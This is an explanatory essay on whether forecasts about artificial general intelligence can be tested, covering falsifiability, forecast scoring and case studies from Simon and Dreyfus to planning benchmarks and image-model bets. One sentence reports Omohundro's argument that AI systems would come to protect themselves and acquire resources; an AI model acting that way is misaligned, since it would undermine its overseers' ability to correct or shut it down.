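# Can predictions about artificial general intelligence be tested?

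## Claims about present systems, forecasts and what it takes to test them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work, though definitions differ in the details. People have been predicting something like it for about as long as there have been computers. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing expected that by 2000 machines would pass a test of human-like conversation about 30% of the time. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth College workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes a database of 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012.

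Forecasts of when AGI will arrive still vary widely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found company leaders who expected AGI within one to four years, prediction markets centred on the 2030s, and a large survey of researchers with a median of 2047. The survey used a stricter definition of AGI, which makes its date later. Judging which forecast is right first requires establishing what kind of claim each one makes.

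### Four kinds of claim

A *claim about present systems* is a statement about what an existing AI system can or cannot do, and anyone with access to the system can check it now. A *forecast* is a statement that something will happen by a given date, ideally with a probability. A *claim of a limit in principle* is a statement that no system of a given kind could ever do something. A *conditional claim* is a statement about what would follow if some event happened. Armstrong and colleagues give the example that a human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. They also count limits and conditionals as predictions, because anyone who believes one should expect a different future from someone who doesn't.

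The sentence "language models cannot plan" can be any of the four. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Planning, in the technical sense, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. For example, a plan for moving a package from Paris to London might be to load it in Paris, drive to London and unload it.

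| Kind of claim | "Language models cannot plan", read this way | What would show it to be false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present systems | Today's models fail on a stated set of planning problems | A test today |
| Forecast | No language model will solve 90% of that set by the end of 2027 | One model doing so before the deadline |
| Limit in principle | No language model could ever plan, however large or well trained | One clear success, at any date |
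| Conditional | If a haulage firm lets a language model plan its routes unaided, packages will go astray | A firm doing this and the packages arriving |

In practice, a single paper can mix claims about present systems with claims about what a whole type of model can do. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) reported that, on average, only about 12% of the plans written by OpenAI's GPT-4, the best model in that test, ran without errors and reached the goal. They also held that models of this type cannot plan by themselves at all, which no success rate can establish.

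### From a failure today to a failure later

The argument that gets from the percentage to the "cannot" turns up all over the field. It has this form:

1. The system fails at X.
2. The failure has cause C.
3. C will persist in later systems.
4. So later systems will fail at X too.

Here X is writing valid plans, and Kambhampati and colleagues offered two related candidates for C. The first is that a language model spends the same time on each token no matter how hard the question is, which they thought was incompatible with principled reasoning. The second is that it seems to retrieve approximate memories of plans instead of working plans out as a real planner would.

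The third step is the *linking premise*, the assumption that connects how systems behave now to how later ones will behave. People often leave it unstated. Armstrong and colleagues recommend making such assumptions explicit because the disagreement is usually about them, and they think it is fair to reconstruct premises the predictor never consciously used.

A test run today reaches only step 1. Kambhampati and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on the cause. They disguised the names of the actions and objects in Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program. GPT-4, given no worked example, answered 210 of 600 problems correctly with the original names and only one with the disguised names. That is what one would expect if the model had been relying on remembered text, so the result gives some support to the retrieval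 explanation. But that explanation is still an inference from behaviour that other causes might also produce, and no experiment on GPT-4 could show what its successors would be like.

In September 2024 OpenAI released a successor, o1-preview, which writes out a private chain of reasoning before it answers and varies the length of that chain with the problem. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave it the same 600 Blocksworld problems. It solved 97.8% of them, and 52.8% of the disguised ones. On 110 longer problems it solved under 24%, and it recognised only 27 of 100 impossible problems as impossible. But the amount of computation behind an answer was no longer fixed regardless of difficulty, so on that account of C the linking premise had failed, although the original measurements remained valid.

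Later models did much better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks modelled on those of an international planning competition, some with hundreds of blocks, and allowed the models no outside tools. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they tested for a later version of the study, solved 245, against 234 for the best conventional planner. It still solved 231 when they replaced every name with a random string, though some of that score may reflect recognition, since its reasoning showed it identifying four of the eight puzzle types despite the random names. Conventional planners still cost far less to run and keep a clear lead where the task is to find the shortest plan. But the claim that language models cannot plan, taken as a forecast about the products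 people call language models, held for about two years.

### "Never", "eventually" and "by 2027"

One clear success at planning would refute the claim that no language model will ever plan and confirm the claim that language models will eventually plan. No number of failures would prove the first claim or refute the second, because a later model might succeed. Success and failure are both informative only if the claim includes a date. If the claim is that a model will pass a given test by the end of 2027, then on 1 January 2028 we will know whether it was true.

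The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) based his account of science on this asymmetry. He held that a theory is scientific only if it is *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example that one black swan refutes "all swans are white", but failing to find a unicorn in one place doesn't refute "unicorns exist". Popper did not regard unfalsifiable ideas as meaningless or useless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he asked people who appeal to observations in support of a theory to agree beforehand which ones would count against it.

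A limit in principle can also rest on a proof, which is much stronger support than repeated failures, provided the proof applies to the task in question. Kambhampati and colleagues pointed out that no procedure can guarantee an answer in every case when asked whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. A system that always answers in constant time therefore can't settle all such questions, but no other system can either, and stacking five blocks is not a problem of that kind. Armstrong and colleagues make a similar point about a theorem that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance. The theorem doesn't rule out AGI, because it still allows for a machine that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

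Some claims survive a bad result by being narrowed. Valmeekam and colleagues kept "LLMs Still Can't Plan" in their title and classed o1 as something new, a "Large Reasoning Model". They had some reason to, since OpenAI itself had announced o1 as a fresh start and reset its numbering. Popper's test for such revisions is whether the revised theory makes new predictions that could fail, which an *ad hoc* revision does not. When the orbit of Uranus disagreed with Newton's laws, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, worked out where it had to be, and found Neptune.

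By that standard the reclassification does fairly well. It implies that models without the new training should keep failing, and GPT-4.1, a later model of the older type, solved none of the disguised tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set. The 2024 position paper had also limited its claim to models working "by themselves", and a footnote excluded training on step-by-step data. The narrower claim may well be right, but it is much less useful to anyone who wanted to know what AI would be able to do in 2026.

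### Writing the rules first

If two people had bet in February 2024 on whether any language model would score above 90% on those 600 Blocksworld problems by the end of the year, o1-preview's score of 97.8% that September might not have settled the bet. The person who bet against it could have refused to pay on the grounds that o1 isn't a language model, and both could have cited respectable authorities.

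*Resolution criteria* are the rules, fixed in advance, that decide whether a forecast came true. For this bet, they would have to specify which systems and problems count, how many attempts are allowed, whether the model may call other software, and who checks the plans. Even small choices matter. For example, o1-preview sometimes returned an empty plan with no explanation for the impossible problems, and Valmeekam and colleagues marked these answers as wrong. Setting such criteria for AGI is far harder because the parties must first agree on what the term covers.

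Even when a criterion is precise, a system can meet it without having the ability it was meant to measure. Sarma and colleagues discuss MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. But when researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 could guess the missing text 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Corrêa and colleagues wrote new planning tasks to reduce the risk that models had already seen them.

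### Scoring forecasts that come with a probability

Most careful forecasts are probabilities, so a single outcome can't falsify them. If someone gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast hasn't been contradicted, because events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

A long series of forecasts is easier to test than a single one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to each of fifty unrelated events, and twenty of them occur. If the probabilities were right, the chance of twenty or more occurring would be below one in ten million. The forecasts don't strictly rule out this result, but nobody would go on trusting them.

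The usual way to grade such a series is the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each question one takes the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 10%, and only the first and third happen. The scores are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, which average 0.31. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. The forecaster favored the correct outcome on two of the three questions but still did worse than that, because the third forecast was confident and wrong.

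The squaring also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating or hedging.

A related idea is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Forecasts can be well calibrated but still not very informative. If fifty of a hundred questions come out yes, someone who answers 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated. So is someone who answers 90% to fifty questions, of which 45 come out yes, and 10% to the other fifty, of which five do. The second person has a better Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.25, because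 their forecasts separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

### How far one result should move a belief

Scores grade people. To see what a single result does to a theory, one needs *Bayes' rule*, which in its odds form is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is under one view than under its rival. In an example with invented numbers, one view is that further training of present kinds of model will lead to AGI, and the rival view is that it won't. A reader starts by giving the first view a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The two sides agree on a hard planning test to be run at the end of the year. People who hold the first view put the chance of a pass at 60%, and people who hold the second put it at 20%.

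If a model passes, the likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3, the odds become 3 to 4, and the reader's probability rises from 20% to about 43%. If every model fails, the ratio is 40/80 = ½, the odds become 1 to 8, and the probability falls to about 11%. Either result should change the reader's estimate by the amount shown, but neither settles the question.

If both sides had given a pass a 60% probability, the ratio would have been 1 and the result should not have changed anyone's mind, however impressive it looked. The linking premise matters here because a result next year tests a theory about the far future only to the extent that the theory makes that result more or less likely than its rivals do. If the theory's supporters won't give a probability for next year's result, or if they give the same one as everyone else, the result can't do much to support or weaken the theory.

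### Why nobody has a score on AGI

All of this works best on questions that resolve often. AGI does not. Sarma and colleagues, writing early in 2026, describe it as a one-time event that has not occurred, so that no one has a *track record* of predicting it, in the sense of a full set of dated predictions scored against outcomes, misses included. (Large language models drafted most of the RAND report's text, with human researchers directing, checking and revising it.)

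Many people predicted AGI by years that have already passed, but these forecasts have all resolved the same way, because AGI has not arrived. Scoring them rewards whoever gave the lowest probability to early dates, and it can't show whether anyone can tell when AGI is close. "AGI by 2015" and "AGI by 2020" are also not independent tests, because both concern the same event.

The older predictions don't inspire much confidence either. Of the 257 in the database that Armstrong and colleagues used, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. Over a third put AI between 15 and 25 years after the prediction, and this pattern held for experts, non-experts and people whose dates had already passed. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to a lack of feedback, since experts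 in any field do badly when they rarely find out whether they were right.

Forecasters can be scored on short-term questions, such as whether a model will pass a given exam by next year, but accuracy on these does not guarantee accuracy about AGI. Sarma and colleagues add that AI researchers know the subject but are not practised forecasters, that skilled forecasters have the opposite problem, and that no data show whose judgement should weigh more. Quantitative models are no better, because single teams usually build them, some of their inputs are uncertain by factors of ten or more, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results. The RAND report rates trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and specific dates for AGI as weak ones.

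Forecasts can also change what they predict. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It became a target for the whole chip industry, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An optimistic AGI forecast may likewise attract money and talent that help bring AGI about, and an alarming one may lead to rules that slow its development. So a forecast can come true even if its reasoning was unsound, or fail because people acted on it.

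### Is the dispute empirical at all?

Popper doubted that anyone could forecast history scientifically. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but society is neither. A trend, unlike a law, can stop when the conditions behind it change. And if the future depends on discoveries nobody has made yet, nobody can derive it now. Armstrong and colleagues make a milder version of the last point by distinguishing goals that need only "grind" from goals that need insight. Their 2014 example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved at the time. It is hard to see how anyone could predict the date of a proof. People can still state probabilities and have their forecasts scored, but these difficulties are a reason to give wide ranges.

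In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the dispute over whether AGI will transform society is fundamentally a philosophical disagreement about history and technological change. They say every position depends on scientifically unprovable answers to three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, over what time frames we can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stall. They think people who are sure AGI is coming bear the heaviest burden of proof, and they warn that such certainty feeds a race that could bring AGI about.

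They are surely right that the two sides interpret the same data through different views of history. Sarma and colleagues report a related suspicion that the field lacks shared standards for what counts as evidence. If so, more data alone may not end the argument, because the two sides would disagree about how strongly each result favors one hypothesis over another (the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule).

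But proof is a very strict standard, and by Popper's account no scientific law meets it either. The question about intelligence matters much less if one defines AGI by the work a system can do. Assumptions about the shape of progress also sometimes yield numbers. One of Fisher and Severini's examples is Theodore Modis, a critic of exponential forecasts who thinks most growth follows an S-curve and levels off. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72%. Adoption in the United States is now about 92%. Modis had called the figure notional, and a curve with a higher ceiling would fit the new data well enough, but the higher ceiling would also be a prediction.

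## Simon and Newell against Dreyfus on what computers can do

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, with whom he had written some of the first AI programs. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), predicted that computers would do four things within ten years.

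The address also claimed that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create", and forecast that "in a visible future" such machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This forecast is close to what people now mean by AGI, but unlike the four predictions it had no deadline, and nobody can say when "a visible future" ends.

| By November 1967 a computer would | When it happened |
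| --- | --- |
| be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov |
| discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | Arguably 1996; beyond dispute by 2026 |
| write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No clear date |
| provide the form of most theories in psychology, as programs or statements about programs | Not met |

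All four missed the deadline. The date for the theorem depends on what counts as important. In 1996 the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but few people outside the subject had heard of it. The music prediction is vaguer, because Simon and Newell didn't specify which critics or how many. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for genuine Bach. That is impressive, but it isn't critical acceptance. As for psychology, Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech. Many psychologists now build computational models, but most of their theories are still in words.

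In a 1998 email exchange about the source of the chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon wrote that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons. Deep Blue had won the year before, so he had a point about the direction of progress, but chess had taken forty years instead of ten. Without their dates, the predictions amount only to a claim that these things will eventually happen. A *Letter to the Editor* replying to the 1958 paper had already advised anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet in their own time never to make negative predictions.

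### Dreyfus's reply

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made negative predictions. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate its AI programme, which Newell and Simon ran. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

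Much of the paper checks the four predictions two years before they were due. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. One reviewer had celebrated a computer's "new" proof about isosceles triangles, which Dreyfus traced back to Pappus, around AD 300. In 1960 the geometry program's creator had said that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they weren't. US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and one of its pioneers now called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation grim. Dreyfus thought these cases all followed the same pattern of quick success on simple tasks, then diminishing returns.

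Two leading AI researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, anyone who climbs a tree has made progress toward reaching the moon. In 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw had written that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would produce important theorems and good music. They had little support for this linking premise. Early success on easy problems was likely whether or not the same methods worked on hard ones, so the successes had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

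The same reasoning limits what Dreyfus could conclude from the failures. Programs might have stalled because the method was hopeless or because the computers were too small, so he needed a separate argument that the difficulties were permanent.

Dreyfus's critique began with what he called the *associationist assumption*, the idea that all thinking breaks down into simple, determinate steps. His book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) divided this into four assumptions. The biological assumption is that the brain works through on-off switches, as a digital computer does. The psychological assumption is that the mind processes bits of information according to formal rules. The epistemological assumption is that people can formalise all knowledge, even if the mind doesn't use the formal version. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts that each make sense independently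 of the others.

Against this, Dreyfus described three things people do that he thought rules could not capture:

- *Fringe consciousness* is taking account of things without attending to them. A chess player in one of Simon's transcripts begins, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended". Only then does the player start working through moves one by one. Dreyfus thought it implausible that the player had first unconsciously checked every piece.
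- *Essence/accident discrimination*, or insight, is seeing which features of a problem matter. Newell, Shaw and Simon's planning program relied on a division between essential and inessential operations, but the programmers had made that division themselves.
- *Ambiguity tolerance* is leaving meanings only as precise as the situation requires. A word gets its meaning from its context, and the context gets its meaning from the words, so a machine that must fix every meaning in advance goes round in a circle.

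Dreyfus's best example of why this might limit computers is betting on horses. A machine can consider each horse's age, jockey and past results. But the result may depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod, or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody can list every such fact beforehand. If the machine tries to examine them all, it will never finish, and if it excludes some, it will sometimes miss the one that matters.

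Dreyfus concluded that computers would do well at rote association and at simple formal tasks such as checkers. He thought they would make only limited progress on complex formal tasks, such as chess and Go, and none on everyday activities without formal rules. Such activities included translating natural language in context, solving riddles and recognising varied or distorted patterns.

### What happened to his claims

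Dreyfus was making claims of three different kinds, and they did not fare equally well.

Dreyfus's description of the programs of the day was largely accurate, though part of it soon became outdated. In 1965 he wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). AI researchers were delighted. Seymour Papert, also at MIT, drafted a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter on the accusation that Simon had hidden the field's difficulties. The defeat showed that programs had improved since 1965 and could get better at chess than Dreyfus had suggested. But Dreyfus was a weak player, and the game was not evidence about translation or riddles.

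A bet made the following year was a much better test. David Levy, then Scottish chess champion, bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Others joined later, and the stakes against him reached £1,250. In 1978 Levy played Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University and one of the strongest of its time. He lost one game and drew another, but won the match and the bet. The bet named the player, the contest and the deadline, so nobody could argue about the result. The 1957 chess prediction was also far off, since computers still couldn't beat Levy, a much easier opponent than the world champion, more than ten years after Simon and Newell's deadline.

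Levy admitted afterwards that his opponent was far stronger than he had thought possible in 1968. In 1989 another program, Deep Thought, beat him 4–0, so he would have lost a bet that no computer would ever beat him.

Dreyfus's second kind of claim concerned symbolic methods, in which programmers write explicit rules and the machine searches through possibilities. He was wrong about chess but mostly right about language and vision. He wrote that because a chess program must discard some lines of play unexamined, "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He added that for chess this was only a practical objection, since a machine could in principle calculate everything. Deep Blue came nowhere near calculating everything, but it beat the world champion by searching about 200 million positions a second with rules and evaluations that people had largely designed. In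 language and vision, decades of hand-written rules never produced a program that could recognise everyday objects reliably or follow an ordinary conversation.

Neural networks eventually did both. A neural network is a program that adjusts the strengths of numerical connections until its outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody has to write down the rules. Dreyfus and his brother later described this approach as the historic rival of symbolic AI, one that modeled intelligence as learning rather than problem solving and used statistics rather than logic. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to pick out promising moves and then searched ahead from them. This is fairly close to how Dreyfus had described a human chess player.

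But these networks run on digital computers, and his third kind of claim was about digital computers themselves. He wrote that machines able to handle everyday, informal situations "could not be digital computers", and that in the long run the field would need "non-digital automata". This claim of a limit in principle has failed. Digital computers now translate in context, solve riddles and recognise distorted patterns, all of which he had classed as entirely beyond them.

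Dreyfus had come close to seeing how this could happen. He granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including the brain, but he dismissed the idea because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them would take too long. Neural networks do not simulate a brain, and it turned out that they did not need to. People and machines may arrive at their answers in different ways, as Dreyfus held, but his prediction about what the machines would be able to do was still wrong.

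### The verdict in 2014

Armstrong and colleagues included Dreyfus in their five case studies of famous AI predictions. They called his predictions "astoundingly prescient" for 1965 and thought he was often right for the right reasons, for example about how much trouble ambiguity would cause. They thought his main error was pushing his predictions to extremes. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that AI's achievements were impossible, but they judged him on the 1965 text, which strongly suggests a limit to progress.

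Armstrong and colleagues also pointed out that few people in 1965 had good reason to believe Dreyfus, an outsider with no background in AI who was contradicting the experts. By contrast, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, another of the case studies, included the designer of an early IBM computer and the founder of information theory, and they had broken their plan into sensible parts. Armstrong and colleagues thought the organisers' estimate would have seemed the most reliable one available at the time, but it was wildly wrong. Two famous cases can't show that outsiders predict better than experts, and Armstrong and colleagues think outsiders are usually wrong. They say only that the experts of 1965 should have given Dreyfus some chance of being right, and then watched whether the cycle of success and stalling continued.

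The case study of the inventor Ray Kurzweil is the only one of the five with a numerical score. In 1999 Kurzweil published a large set of predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers assessed 172 of them, allowing two extra years, and 42% of their assessments were "true" or "weakly true". That is a respectable result for specific predictions ten years ahead, but Kurzweil had scored himself much higher in his own reviews, at 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Simon was similarly generous in judging his own predictions, which is a good reason to have predictions assessed by someone other than the person who made them.

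The other two cases were philosophical arguments. John Searle's Chinese room is a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written instructions. Searle meant it to show that running a program is not the same as understanding, and he said it set no limit on what a machine could do. Armstrong and colleagues still drew predictions from the intuitions behind it. One was that the symbolic AI of 1980 would not succeed, which they counted as correct. Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems of almost any design would come to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues found this argument more convincing as a warning about what could happen than as a claim about what would happen.

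### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have a proof, which Dreyfus never had. They quote Simon's line about machines that think as a forerunner of a mistake they see throughout AI today, which is to conclude that because thinking is a form of computation, engineers can build a thinking machine in practice. They accept the premise but deny that the conclusion follows. They conclude that anything engineers produce in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of a human mind.

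The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from examples. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it, and the engineer can draw as many as she likes from a distribution *D*. Situations are strings of up to *n* bits, so *n* measures how complex they can be. For each situation, some set *Bₛ* of all the possible behaviours *B* counts as human-like. The engineer has to find a program *A*, within a given size limit, that satisfies

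Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The first term on the right is the score from choosing at random. The second, *ε*(*n*), is a margin that may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as 1/*n*². If half of all behaviours are human-like and *n* is 100, a score of 50.01% would be enough with that margin. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and a suitable program definitely exists.

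Even so, van Rooij and colleagues prove that the problem is *intractable*. No method can solve it in an amount of time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*, so the cost becomes astronomical as situations get more complex. (This relies on the standard assumption that a large class of problems known as NP-hard has no efficient solution, even with the help of randomness.)

The proof is by contradiction:

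1. Take a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some small, efficient program predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that this puzzle is intractable.
3. Suppose the engineer had a fast learning method. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and test the program it produces on new strings. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
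4. If that program clearly beats guessing, the first case holds. If not, the second does.
5. The fast method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so there is no such method.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects to the third step. The engineer's method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the strings in the puzzle can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a method might work very well on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle. The proof shows that no fast method learns every distribution of this kind. Researchers have known for decades that some simple functions are too hard to learn from examples, including some that were designed to be hard to learn, as in cryptography.

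Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by applying the argument to images. The mathematics doesn't depend on *D* being about people, so the same argument would "prove" that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, though neural networks were doing so by 2012. The argument would even "prove" that a machine can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

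This objection seems decisive against the claim that van Rooij and colleagues have proved AGI through learning to be infeasible. They describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because they gave the engineer favourable conditions. But they also made her task harder by requiring a method that can cope with any distribution, and they never show that the real task is at least as hard as the one they set her. Human behaviour is highly structured. People mostly write grammatical sentences and make legal chess moves, and a learning method with suitable built-in preferences can exploit that structure.

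Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. Someone might repair the argument by showing that human behaviour contains patterns too hard to learn. They would first need a mathematical definition of "human-like", and they would have to avoid examples that are hard for uninteresting reasons, such as predicting a message encrypted with a secret key.

### What could count against applying the theorem

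Experiments cannot refute a theorem, but they can provide evidence about whether it applies to real systems. That depends on whether human behaviour is about as hard to learn as the worst distributions the proof allows.

Van Rooij and colleagues draw a testable consequence from the theorem. They say existing AI systems fail to meet even its very low standard of doing slightly better than chance. This looks false for at least one kind of behaviour. Given the beginning of a human-written text, a language model picks the next word correctly far more often than random choice from its vocabulary would. It does so for long and varied texts, after an amount of training that companies can afford.

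They could reply that the theorem applies as *n* grows, and that the texts are still too short, or next words too small a part of human behaviour, to count against it. This reply is logically sound, since no finite set of results can contradict a statement about sufficiently large *n*. But then the theorem can't support a forecast about the next few decades either, unless they say roughly how complex a situation has to be before learning fails.

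With such a figure, the two sides could run a proper test. They would agree in advance on a set of increasingly complex situations and on what counts as human-like in each, then measure how the score and the resources needed for training change. If systems stayed well above chance and the resources needed grew slowly, it would become much less plausible that the theorem applies to human behaviour. If performance collapsed towards chance however much training the systems received, the claim that the theorem applies would gain support.

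Deciding afterwards which results count would spoil the test. Van Rooij and colleagues write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". Their suspicion has some basis, since they cite studies in which apparent likeness disappeared under stricter testing. But if people applied it as a general rule, they would treat every success as evidence of a bad test, and no result could count against van Rooij and colleagues' view.

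Even a successful version of the proof would show a limit only on how closely a machine can imitate people. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without having to choose the moves a human would have chosen. If AGI means being able to do the work people do, a machine could qualify while behaving quite unlike a person.

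## The bet on whether image models could follow complex descriptions

In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. The pictures were often striking, but the program made mistakes when a description called for several objects arranged in a particular way. It would draw a red sphere, a blue cube and a yellow pyramid but stack them wrongly. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, gave it fourteen deliberately difficult descriptions, or *prompts*, and generated ten pictures for each. For nine of the prompts, none of the ten pictures fully matched. Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022), in *DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes*, found that it had trouble with eight features of grammar, including word order and negation.

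Everyone accepted that DALL-E 2 failed in this way. The disagreement was about how long such failures would last.

Scott Alexander had trouble getting an image model to follow complex descriptions when he was designing stained-glass windows. He wanted a woman in a library with a raven holding a key in its mouth, and he got libraries with windows in them and no key. In *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he guessed that "a slightly better language model would solve most of" these problems, probably within months. A commenter called Vitor thought this was naive. Vitor believed the program failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving this seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

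### Marcus's argument from compositionality

In *Horse rides astronaut*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in more detail that the problem was fundamental. It concerns *compositionality*, the way the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts and how they fit together. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but describe different events.

Marcus's main example was Imagen, a Google program announced in May 2022. It could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but all four of its attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut failed. Some people suggested that the program had never seen such a scene or had learned that horses are too heavy to ride people. Then a Google scientist found a different wording that produced the right picture. Marcus concluded that Imagen could draw the scene and that the problem was how it connected words to pictures. If so, when it correctly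 drew an astronaut riding a horse, it was probably doing something closer to matching keywords than to understanding the description.

That is an inference about the cause of a failure in 2022. To extend it to later systems, Marcus added that these programs take in a sentence as a string of words and never work out a tree of which words modify which, so he saw no reason to expect them to become fully sensitive to grammar. This added premise is open to doubt, because a neural network might learn to track such relations without anyone building in a tree.

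The pseudonymous writer Gwern offered another, more mundane explanation in *Image scaling works*. Gwern suspected that one unusual feature of DALL-E 2's design had made its compositionality worse, but admitted to not fully understanding why. If Gwern was right, the failures were weak evidence about image programs in general.

### The same argument about language models

Marcus had already made a similar case about text. In January 2020 he published a list of easy questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong. For example, it gave a total of 24 cookies for four plates with one cookie on each. He took these errors as a sign that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. Later that year he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 in a similar way. It wrote "You are now dead" as the continuation of a story in which someone drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice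 in it.

In June 2022 Alexander tried fifteen of these examples on a newer version of GPT-3 and described the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. The model got between five and seven of the nine examples that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking was, and he gave it four and a half out of six on those that the earlier GPT-3 had failed. He expected later image models to correct DALL-E's mistakes too. But he stressed that none of this proved Marcus wrong, since a program could stop making every known mistake and still lack something that people have.

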